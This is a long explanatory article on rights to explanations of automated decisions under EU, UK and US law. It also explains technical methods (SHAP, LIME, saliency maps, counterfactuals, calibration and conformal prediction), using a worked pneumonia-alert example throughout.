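The GDPR mainly helps people contest decisions, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 also tries to help people intervene. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (usually its developer) to make it transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. A hospital using the pneumonia model could therefore expect to learn how often the alerts are wrong and how to read a score of 0.80, but not necessarily the reasons for tonight's alert.

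Article 86 gives the affected person a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right can apply when a human took the decision on the basis of the system's output. But it covers only uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, and does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. A diagnostic model normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because the annex lists its use, so the pneumonia patient would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Cars come under separate vehicle-safety legislation, and Articles 13, 14 and 86 do not apply to them directly.

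The EU's amendments to the Act have postponed Articles 13 and 14 until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it depends on rules for classifying systems as high-risk that were also postponed, so its practical effect before December 2027 is debatable.

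Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, applicable from 20 November 2026 through national laws, gives borrowers a separate right to an explanation. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the lender must, on request, give a clear and comprehensible explanation that includes the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The borrower can then state a point of view and ask for a review. As Górski points out, "involves" is a much lower threshold than "solely", so a bank cannot avoid the duty by having an employee confirm each refusal. The term "logic" remains vague and could mean anything from a notice that the bank used AI to a set of formulas.

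### The United Kingdom

In February 2026, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow significant automated decisions more freely. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. Ministers can add detail by regulation, for example on what counts as meaningful involvement. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account, but it doesn't bind them.

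In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator) published guidance with the Alan Turing Institute that distinguishes six types of explanation. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in non-technical language, and a responsibility explanation says who developed and runs the system and whom to ask for a review. A data explanation says which data was used in the decision and how. The other three describe what the organisation did to make the system fair, to make it safe and accurate, and to monitor its impact on people. The pneumonia patient would need the rationale and data explanations to find an error, and the responsibility explanation to know whom to contact about it. An account of safety testing would be more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

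In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal position "patchy and confused". *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), its report, warns that people often do not know that AI is affecting them, which makes them unlikely to ask for an explanation. The committee also objects that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less able to identify risks. This gap in knowledge also weakens duties to explain, because deployers cannot pass on information that developers have not given them. The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

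### The United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a program decides. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, so American law also demands a degree of faithfulness. But the official commentary on the rule does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Someone refused for a short credit history can dispute that reason if it is false, but does not learn why a short history matters, which was Taylor's complaint in the case of the mortgage applicant.

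The main rule for clinical software is a condition of exemption from medical device regulation, so developers have an incentive to meet it. Under a 2016 law, software that makes recommendations to clinicians can qualify for the exemption only if clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, its inputs, its underlying logic, the data behind it and the results of validation, along with relevant information about the individual patient, such as missing values.

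The FDA regulates software for time-critical decisions as a device, because a clinician in a hurry is likely to follow it without a proper review. It would also regulate a model that displayed only a number, such as 0.80. Device regulation examines the software's safety and effectiveness but does not guarantee anyone an explanation of a particular alert.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who explains to whom | What the explanation must contain | Act it mainly serves |
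|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Organisation or scoring agency to decision subject | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Contest |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider to deployer and overseers | Purpose, accuracy, limits, risks, how to interpret and override outputs | Intervene |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Contest |
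| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to borrower | Logic, risks, significance and effects of the automated processing | Contest |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Organisation to decision subject | Information about the automated decision | Contest |
| US credit rules | Lender to refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | Contest |
| US test for clinical software | Developer to clinician | The basis of the recommendation, in reviewable form | Intervene |

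None of these explanations is mainly meant to help people correct a system, although the GDPR's right of access helps them correct a record. The pneumonia patient has no clear right to the reasons for an alert that a clinician has reviewed. Nothing in the table entitles the driver to an explanation.

### Explanation or justification

Even when a rule applies, a company can comply with it without helping the recipient understand the decision. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction" and attributes it to the methods companies use. Developers created explainable AI to find faults in their models, so its output suits their needs. Consumers need to know what they can do about a decision, and they cannot learn that from a statement that their age contributed 40 per cent to a rejection. Górski therefore reads the right to explanation as including a legal justification, which sets out the facts of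 the case, the relevant laws and contract terms, and an argument leading from them to the decision.

The model for such an explanation is a court judgment, in which the judge has to give reasons but does not have to describe the brain activity behind them. A Polish court that relies on an expert's opinion cannot justify its decision simply by saying that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify its decision simply by pointing to a credit score.

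There is some evidence for the diagnosis. Górski cites studies in which lawyers were unsure what to make of text marked to show which passages had most influenced a classification. PPC Land reports that the AP's draft guidance refers to an interdisciplinary study, which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person concerned. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) mentions a systematic review that found most of the academic literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. But Górski offers no test of whether a justification would help people contest decisions more successfully.

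But an organisation can write a good justification for a decision it reached for other reasons. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of expert rules to check them, but concedes that such models produce convincing falsehoods. If the pneumonia score was high because of a mistyped oxygen reading, a well-argued justification citing the treatment guidelines would make the mistake harder to find. The requirement to disclose what was "actually applied" guards against this, so a justification has to supplement a faithful explanation, not replace it.

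## Inputs, factors and counterfactuals

The simplest faithful explanation of an automated decision is a list of the values the software used. For the pneumonia alert, the list would contain the patient's temperature, oxygen level and every other input, exactly as the model received them. The list requires no special method to produce, and it can reveal errors that more sophisticated explanations miss.

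### The input record

Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank's software rejects because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio might be wrong because of a clerical error, a faulty formula or old data. If the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, she could work out that hers already was and that something had gone wrong. If it instead told her, just as truthfully, that a larger deposit would have secured the loan, she would start saving and never discover the mistake. If the bank shows her the whole record, she can find the error wherever it is.

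Methods that analyse the model miss such errors because they take its inputs as given. If someone types the patient's oxygen level as 79 per cent instead of 97, an analysis of the model will correctly identify low oxygen as a cause of the high score, and a clinician will probably believe it. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the record with the patient.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note that loan applicants usually know only the data they entered themselves. The lender also uses its own databases and outside sources such as court judgments, which may concern a different person with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore let people see their data and, as Huang and Grote also propose, test what-if cases on the model. If a patient's oxygen level was recorded wrongly, for example, their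 representative could enter the correct one and see whether the alert disappeared.

The record can't expose a fault in the model, and a patient who receives two hundred entries may not know which ones to check. In the driving case, the record would list the objects the software had registered, but not the pedestrian. An investigator could notice her absence by comparing the list with the camera footage, but only after the crash.

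### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution methods give each input a share of the credit for the output. SHAP, for example, uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members.

The calculation is easy to follow if the pneumonia model has only two yes-or-no inputs, fever and low oxygen. It gives a risk of 0.10 to a patient with neither sign, 0.30 with fever alone, 0.40 with low oxygen alone and 0.80 with both. Our patient has both, so there is a difference of 0.70 to divide. The amount that each sign adds depends on whether the other is already present, so the method tries both orders and takes the average:

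- Fever adds 0.20 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.30) and 0.40 if it comes second (from 0.40 to 0.80), so its share is 0.30.
- Low oxygen adds 0.30 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.40) and 0.50 if it comes second (from 0.30 to 0.80), so its share is 0.40.

For a model with n inputs, the general formula, which Popoola and Sheppard also give, is:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

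Here φ(j) is the share of input j, S is a set of other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j, and the second is how much the output changes when j is added to S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. With two inputs there are four combinations to evaluate, but with twenty there are more than a million, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

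Shapley values are attractive because the shares always add up to the whole difference, two inputs that contribute equally get equal shares, and an input that never changes the output gets nothing. But the shares hide how inputs interact. Fever alone adds 0.20 and low oxygen alone adds 0.30. The remaining 0.20 of the 0.70 difference arises only when the two signs occur together, and the calculation splits it equally between them. A clinician who sees only the shares of 0.30 and 0.40 can't tell that the combination mattered.

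The shares also depend on what the method substitutes for a missing input. SHAP typically averages over values from the training data, while other versions compare the case with a single reference case. The calculation above compared the patient with someone who had neither sign. If the reference were a patient with fever and normal oxygen, fever would get nothing and low oxygen would get the full difference of 0.50. Both results are correct, but they answer different contrastive questions: why this patient scores higher than one with neither sign, and why this patient scores higher than one with only a fever.

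This choice affects the reasons that American lenders must give for refusing credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later sought to patent. The procedure groups related inputs into factors such as credit history, divides the gap between the applicant and an approved reference applicant among these factors, and gives the factors with the largest shares as the principal reasons. The official commentary on the American rules allows more than one comparison, for example with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. Two lenders could therefore give the same person different reasons while both following the commentary.

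LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, generates many slightly altered versions of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum of the inputs to the results. The weights serve as the explanation. LIME measures the fit by the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output, so a small number means that the sum approximates the model well near this case.

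If LIME gave all four possible patients in the example equal importance, the best fit would be:

risk = 0.05 + 0.30 × fever + 0.40 × low oxygen

The weights happen to equal the Shapley shares. But this formula gives our patient a risk of 0.75 instead of 0.80, because a sum of separate effects can't reproduce an interaction. LIME is supposed to concentrate on cases close to the one being explained. If it used only our patient and the two who differ by one sign, the weights would rise to 0.40 and 0.50. The formula would fit those three patients perfectly, but it would give someone with neither sign a risk of −0.10, which is impossible. The developer chooses how large a neighbourhood to use, and the clinician who reads the weights may never learn what size was chosen.

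### Saliency maps

An X-ray has too many pixels for a list of shares to be readable, so developers display the attributions as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. The basic version uses the gradient, E(x) = ∂S/∂x, where x is the image and S is the model's score. For each pixel, it measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these measurements along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network.

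*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that judging saliency maps by whether they look sensible, as early researchers often did, can be misleading. In the first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Plain gradient maps did change, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized.

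With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, although the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the answer had vanished almost immediately. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so the images had no real connection to the answers. Some methods still produced maps that an analyst could have mistaken for legitimate explanations.

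Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. A clinician who saw the lungs outlined might conclude that the model had examined them, even though the method would have outlined them for any model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to software that locates objects in images, which driving systems rely on. If the map stays the same when the model's weights change, it can't help an engineer learn why the software missed a pedestrian.

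Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the model. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations could expose a model that relied on an irrelevant signal, like the Mount Sinai model that had learned to recognise an X-ray machine. They trained models to depend on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The attribution maps could highlight the tag if someone already suspected it and tested images that contained it. The maps were much worse at revealing the blur, and they did not reliably reveal a signal that nobody was looking for. They also often highlighted the tag in models that did not use it, so an engineer could waste time trying to fix a problem the model did not have.

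The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed models for use. Participants who had not been told about possible false signals did not conclusively reject the defective models, whichever of the three kinds of explanation they saw. Among those who had been told, the only group that did was the one whose explanations measured how much the model depended on a concept chosen in advance, such as the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the more pessimistic conclusion. Using a different way of comparing explanations, it argues that some methods may detect unknown signals. An engineer with a particular suspicion would still do better to test it directly, for instance by covering the tag and running the model again.

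### The nearest different decision

Counterfactual explanations, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, are also based on running the model on altered inputs. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. This explanation doesn't require the bank to describe the model's internal workings or the applicant to understand them.

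The method searches for the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to D(x′) ≠ D(x)

Here x is the actual case, x′ is the altered case, D is the decision and d measures the distance between the two cases. Freiesleben and colleagues note that, in practice, most programs find a close alternative that may not be the closest.

In the pneumonia example, removing the fever lowers the risk from 0.80 to 0.40, and removing the low oxygen lowers it to 0.30. Both results are below the threshold of 0.50, so "without the fever there would have been no alert" and "with normal oxygen there would have been no alert" are both true, and each requires one change. If the inputs were exact measurements, the search would need a rule for whether a degree of temperature is a bigger change than a percentage point of oxygen, and medicine has no natural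 way to compare the two. Wachter and colleagues recognised that the single nearest case might not be the most helpful and suggested giving people several, which also makes explanation hacking harder.

Counterfactuals explain the decision that the hospital bases on the risk score, so they depend on its alert threshold. Shapley shares explain only the score, so changing the threshold does not affect them. If the hospital had set the threshold at 0.35, normal oxygen would still have prevented the alert, but the absence of fever would not.

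It is tempting to read one from the other and assume that removing an input with a large share would reverse the decision. A second invented model shows why this is unsafe:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither sign | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Risk with fever alone | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Risk with low oxygen alone | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Risk with both signs | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shapley share of fever | 0.30 | 0.30 |
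| Shapley share of low oxygen | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Alert if fever is removed | No | Yes |
| Alert if low oxygen is removed | No | Yes |

The shares are identical, but in the second model either sign is enough for an alert, so only removing both would prevent it. A search that tried one change at a time would find no way to prevent the alert. Searching every combination soon takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each added input.

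*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result, which covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference cases. It is linear if, when the inputs don't interact, each one gets the same share as it would if it were the model's only input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

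The share of an output attributed to an input can be used to test whether raising that input would raise the output. The test's sensitivity is its chance of detecting this behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is its chance of giving no false alarm when it is absent. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for moderately flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, the two can never add up to more than 1 when each is taken for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1. The limit arises because, for any share and any behaviour close to the case in question, there is a model that has both. Its behaviour far away, near the reference cases, makes up the difference.

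To test whether a theorem about the least favourable model matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets and compared what the attributions implied with what happened when they changed an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The theorem doesn't apply to simple linear models, for which all these methods give the right answer.

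Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model repeatedly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent, provided its output can't change too abruptly. A hospital's computer could do this for a small model while the patient waits, but a driver couldn't use this method.

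*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Researchers altered each of 116 internal features of a language model and measured the effect. SHAP's estimates of how much a feature mattered correlated modestly with the measured effects, between 0.25 and 0.28. Its estimates of whether a feature pushed the output up or down, which matter even more to someone deciding what to change, had essentially no correlation with them.

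### From a counterfactual to advice

A counterfactual can be true of the model and still be bad advice. A drug that removes the patient's fever would reduce the score from 0.80 to 0.40 and cancel the alert, but the patient would still have pneumonia. Recourse, as Freiesleben and colleagues define it, should change the underlying facts along with the decision, so that a borrower gets the loan and can also repay it.

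Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual method needs no knowledge of causes in the world. They presented this as an advantage, but it is a weakness for someone seeking advice. As Huang and Grote explain, Karimi and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a counterfactual describes what would have to be different but not how to bring it about. The search for a counterfactual usually treats each input as if it could change on its own, although in real life changing one often changes others.

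Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings, in thousands of pounds, add up to at least 60. An applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 10. A search that holds savings fixed will recommend raising income by 10. This is more than necessary if the applicant saves a quarter of any extra income, because a rise of 8 would then add 2 to savings and bring the total to 60.

An explanation can mislead an applicant if it recommends changing one input without considering the effect on others. Suppose a lender advises a refused applicant to earn more, but its model also scores applicants higher for time spent in the same job. An applicant who changes employer to earn more will improve one input and worsen the other, and may be refused again despite following the advice.

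Karimi and colleagues therefore proposed searching for the action that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest set of inputs that would change the decision. Their method uses a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature depends on the others, to calculate how an action would change other features before checking the decision. This solves the problem in principle, but only if the equations are known. A lender that has only records of past borrowers can see that income and savings rise together, but not necessarily which causes the other. Without that knowledge, the lender would be more honest to present a counterfactual as a description of the current decision than as a promise about the next one.

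### When explanations disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that three widely used tests of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One of these tests, comprehensiveness, measures how far the model's score falls when the inputs named in the explanation are removed. Another, sufficiency, measures how far the score falls when only those inputs are kept.

Suppose a larger pneumonia model uses low oxygen and two blood tests, A and B, which carry almost the same information. The patient's score is again 0.80. The factor given in one explanation is low oxygen, and in another it is blood test A.

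| Explanation | Score with the named input removed | Score with only the named input kept |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Blood test A | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Low oxygen is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score more. Removing blood test A does little because blood test B takes its place. Blood test A is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it supports more of the score on its own. Neither measure is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a bare list of important inputs doesn't make clear whether it means that the output depends on those inputs or that they are enough to produce it. The choice of measure should depend on how the recipient will use the explanation. Someone disputing the oxygen reading needs to know whether the score depends on it, so comprehensiveness is more relevant.

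Other tests are too easy to pass. One checks whether the shares add up to the total change in output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method that guarantees this sum will pass automatically. SHAP would pass for both of the models that gave identical shares and opposite counterfactuals. A developer also cannot choose a method by reputation alone, because the benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best in every setting. The paper recommends showing users which method produced an explanation and how accurate that method was in tests.

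Retraining a model can also change its explanations, even when the explanation method stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can simultaneously reflect the individual model, remain stable under retraining and place every input in order. The paper's survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68 per cent. In its credit example, a lender retrains a model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Income ranks as the most important input about half the time, and the debt-to-income ratio does the other half.

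These rankings describe importance across a whole dataset, so the figures do not show how often the explanation of a single refusal would change. But fever and low oxygen often occur together, and their order in the ranking could switch when a hospital updates its model, even if its patients have not changed. Each ranking may be faithful to its own model, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a finding about pneumonia.

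Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie when the data can't show which of two inputs matters more. This brings the rate of reversals below 1 per cent. Averaging suits a developer who wants to know which inputs generally matter. It is less suitable for a patient or a borrower, because the average may not describe the model that made the decision, and European law requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". A hospital could give the patient the shares from the model it used and warn that an equally good model might have put fever first.

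## How sure the system is, and where it is known to fail

An explanation can be faithful even when the output is wrong. Fever and low oxygen may really have produced the score of 0.80, but a clinician deciding whether to override the alert also needs to know how often such scores are wrong. Suppose two hospitals use different models, which give the same patient the same score for the same reasons. At the first hospital, 80 of every 100 patients with this score turn out to have pneumonia, and at the second only 40 do. Clinicians at the two hospitals should respond differently, but they can't tell this from the reasons alone. Greengrass (2026) argues in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that a written rationale likewise cannot establish that anyone has validated the model for this kind of case.

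The chance of error matters because the clinician has to weigh two harms. Let p be the chance of pneumonia, M the harm of leaving it untreated, and N the harm of treating someone who does not have it. Treatment is the better choice when:

p × M > (1 − p) × N, or equivalently p > N / (M + N)

If the two harms are equal, the cut-off is 0.50, which is the hospital's alert threshold. If missing pneumonia is four times as bad as treating it needlessly, the cut-off drops to 0.20. A clinician can weigh the harms differently, but the resulting decision is only as reliable as p.

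### When 0.80 means 80 per cent

A model is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. For a model that predicts pneumonia, this means P(Y = 1 | score = b) = b for every score b, where Y = 1 means the patient has pneumonia. To check this, a hospital could look up 200 past patients with scores close to 0.80. If about 160 had pneumonia, the model is calibrated at that score. If only 120 did, the model is overconfident there, and clinicians should read a score of 0.80 as a 60% chance of pneumonia.

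Neural networks often produce outputs that look like probabilities but are not calibrated. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a final step rescales the network's outputs to lie between 0 and 1, but does not make them match how often the predictions are correct. Developers can learn a correction from cases they held back from training.

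Calibration is not enough by itself. If 30 per cent of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, a model that gives every patient a score of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling who has it. Calibration can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a score of 0.80, and 160 of them have pneumonia. If 96 of the 100 patients over 65 have it, compared with 64 of the 100 younger patients, the score is too low for the older group and too high for the younger one. Methods exist for calibrating a model within many overlapping groups, but Hullman and colleagues note that they often need impractical amounts of data.

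### Noise and lack of data

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, uses the standard terms for two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric for noise in the world and epistemic for a lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however many past cases developers add, because two patients with identical readings may have different diseases, and a model given only those readings cannot tell them apart. Adding cases does reduce epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the training data contain few patients like the one being assessed. It can show up as predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give different predictions for the same case.

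A pneumonia score of 0.50 could be based on 10,000 similar patients, half of whom had the disease, or on only four patients. With 10,000, the clinician should look for information the model lacks, such as another blood test. With four, the clinician has reason to distrust the score, and the developers should collect more cases.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of missing information. A screening model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The paper's method attributed about half of the uncertainty to the input "smoker", which could only be yes or no. An oncologist who saw this said doctors would need to know how much he smoked. Adding thousands of patients with the same yes-or-no entry would not have supplied that information.

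### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

A model can give a high probability for a patient unlike anyone in its training data, so a separate warning is useful. One option is to measure how far the new case is from the training cases. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* recommends showing clinicians this distance next to the range of distances within the training data. If the largest distance in that range is 4 and the new patient's is 9, the prediction is an extrapolation beyond the training data.

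Wang and colleagues instead train a second network to reconstruct the inputs from the model's internal summary of them. The reconstruction should be good for familiar cases and poor for unfamiliar ones. The uncertainty is a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors:

U(x) = Σ w(j) × |x(j) − x̂(j)|

Here x(j) is the real value of input j, x̂(j) is the reconstructed value, and w(j) is that input's share of importance for the prediction. If temperature has an error of 0.1 and a weight of 0.25, and oxygen has an error of 0.6 and a weight of 0.75, the total is 0.025 + 0.45 = 0.475. Oxygen contributes nearly all of this, so the clinician knows to check that reading first.

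The researchers tested several measures of uncertainty on a model trained to recognise three eye diseases and healthy eyes in retinal scans. They added scans of diseases that the model had never seen, paired them with familiar scans, and calculated how often the unseen disease got the higher uncertainty. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Their own measure reached 98 per cent, but a standard one computed from the model's probabilities reached only 39 per cent, so it usually gave the unseen diseases lower uncertainty than the familiar scans. Averaging several separately trained models did no better than guessing.

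The 98 per cent figure calls for some caution because the new scans also came from a different collection. The method flagged scans of familiar diseases from that collection almost as reliably, at 96 per cent. It may therefore have detected a change in how the images were made. If so, a hospital that bought a new scanner could get warnings about most of its patients.

### A set of answers with a guarantee

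Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a recipe that works with any model. Suppose a hospital's model divides a total probability of 1 among pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and each patient has exactly one of them. The hospital wants 90 per cent coverage, meaning the set should include the right diagnosis for 90 per cent of patients. It selects 99 past patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use for training.

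1. For each patient, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. The result is an error score, which is high when the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 error scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. This 90th smallest score is the cut-off. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is no more than 0.85. In other words, include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

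If the model gives the new patient 0.80 for pneumonia, 0.16 for heart failure and 0.04 for chronic lung disease, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

The guarantee follows from how the error scores rank. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined list. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model will produce sets too large to be useful. The argument fails if new patients differ from the earlier ones, for example during an outbreak of a new infection.

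The guarantee is an average over patients. If one patient in ten is under 25, the sets could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and coverage would still be 90 per cent. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no method can do much better without assumptions about the data. When inputs are continuous measurements, probably no past patient had exactly the same values as this one, so past data cannot rule out that this patient is an exception unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. For numerical predictions, a guarantee for each individual without such assumptions would require ranges of infinite average width. Hospitals can obtain guarantees for a few groups chosen in advance, if they have enough data on each.

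The 90 per cent is also an average over the possible samples of 99 past patients, and a hospital has only one sample. Using the method in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), the hospital can be 95 per cent confident only that its coverage is at least about 85 per cent. Hullman and colleagues complain that applied papers sometimes call these sets "personalized". They also note that a set does not rank its members, so a clinician weighing the harms of treatment would still want calibrated probabilities.

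### Handing the case to a human

A system can also abstain, withholding its output and leaving the decision to a person. Developers can set it to abstain when the probability is close to the threshold, the prediction set is large or the case is unfamiliar. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist complained in interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*.

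Some systems that can abstain seldom do so when they should. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested medical language models on questions from which the researchers had removed necessary information. Human judges agreed with 71 per cent of the abstentions they reviewed, but the model had abstained in only 13 per cent of the cases where they thought it should.

Even well-chosen abstentions affect the person who takes over. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 259 US clinicians treated patients described in written cases of acute respiratory failure. A model gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every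 prediction. For the other 134, the system withheld all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The results below cover only the diagnoses for which the system would withhold its prediction.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
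| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the system abstained, needless treatment returned to its original level, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. Some may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the disease, although all of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by only 2 among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the study was too small to test that difference.

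The experiment favored abstention in one respect, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and could withhold every wrong prediction, which no working system can do.

### Showing uncertainty or showing reasons

Several recent experiments tested whether people use a system's output better when they see its uncertainty, its reasons or both. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked eight factual claims with an AI system. Everyone saw a verdict and a percentage showing how certain the system was. One group saw only this, a second also read reasons for the verdict, and a third also read reasons for the uncertainty. The first group accepted wrong verdicts 36 per cent of the time, the second 39 per cent and the third 32 per cent, but these differences were not statistically significant.

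The certainty percentage affected participants, who accepted 63 per cent of verdicts when it was high and 47 per cent when it was low. But following it could not help them, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that high certainty accompanied wrong verdicts as often as right ones. Participants said they relied most on the source documents, which they could open on the same screen. In the group without written reasons, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with reasons. The reasons may therefore have replaced some checking.

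Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. Their own accuracy was 49.8 per cent after they saw its answer and 48.8 per cent after they also saw an explanation, yet their confidence rose.

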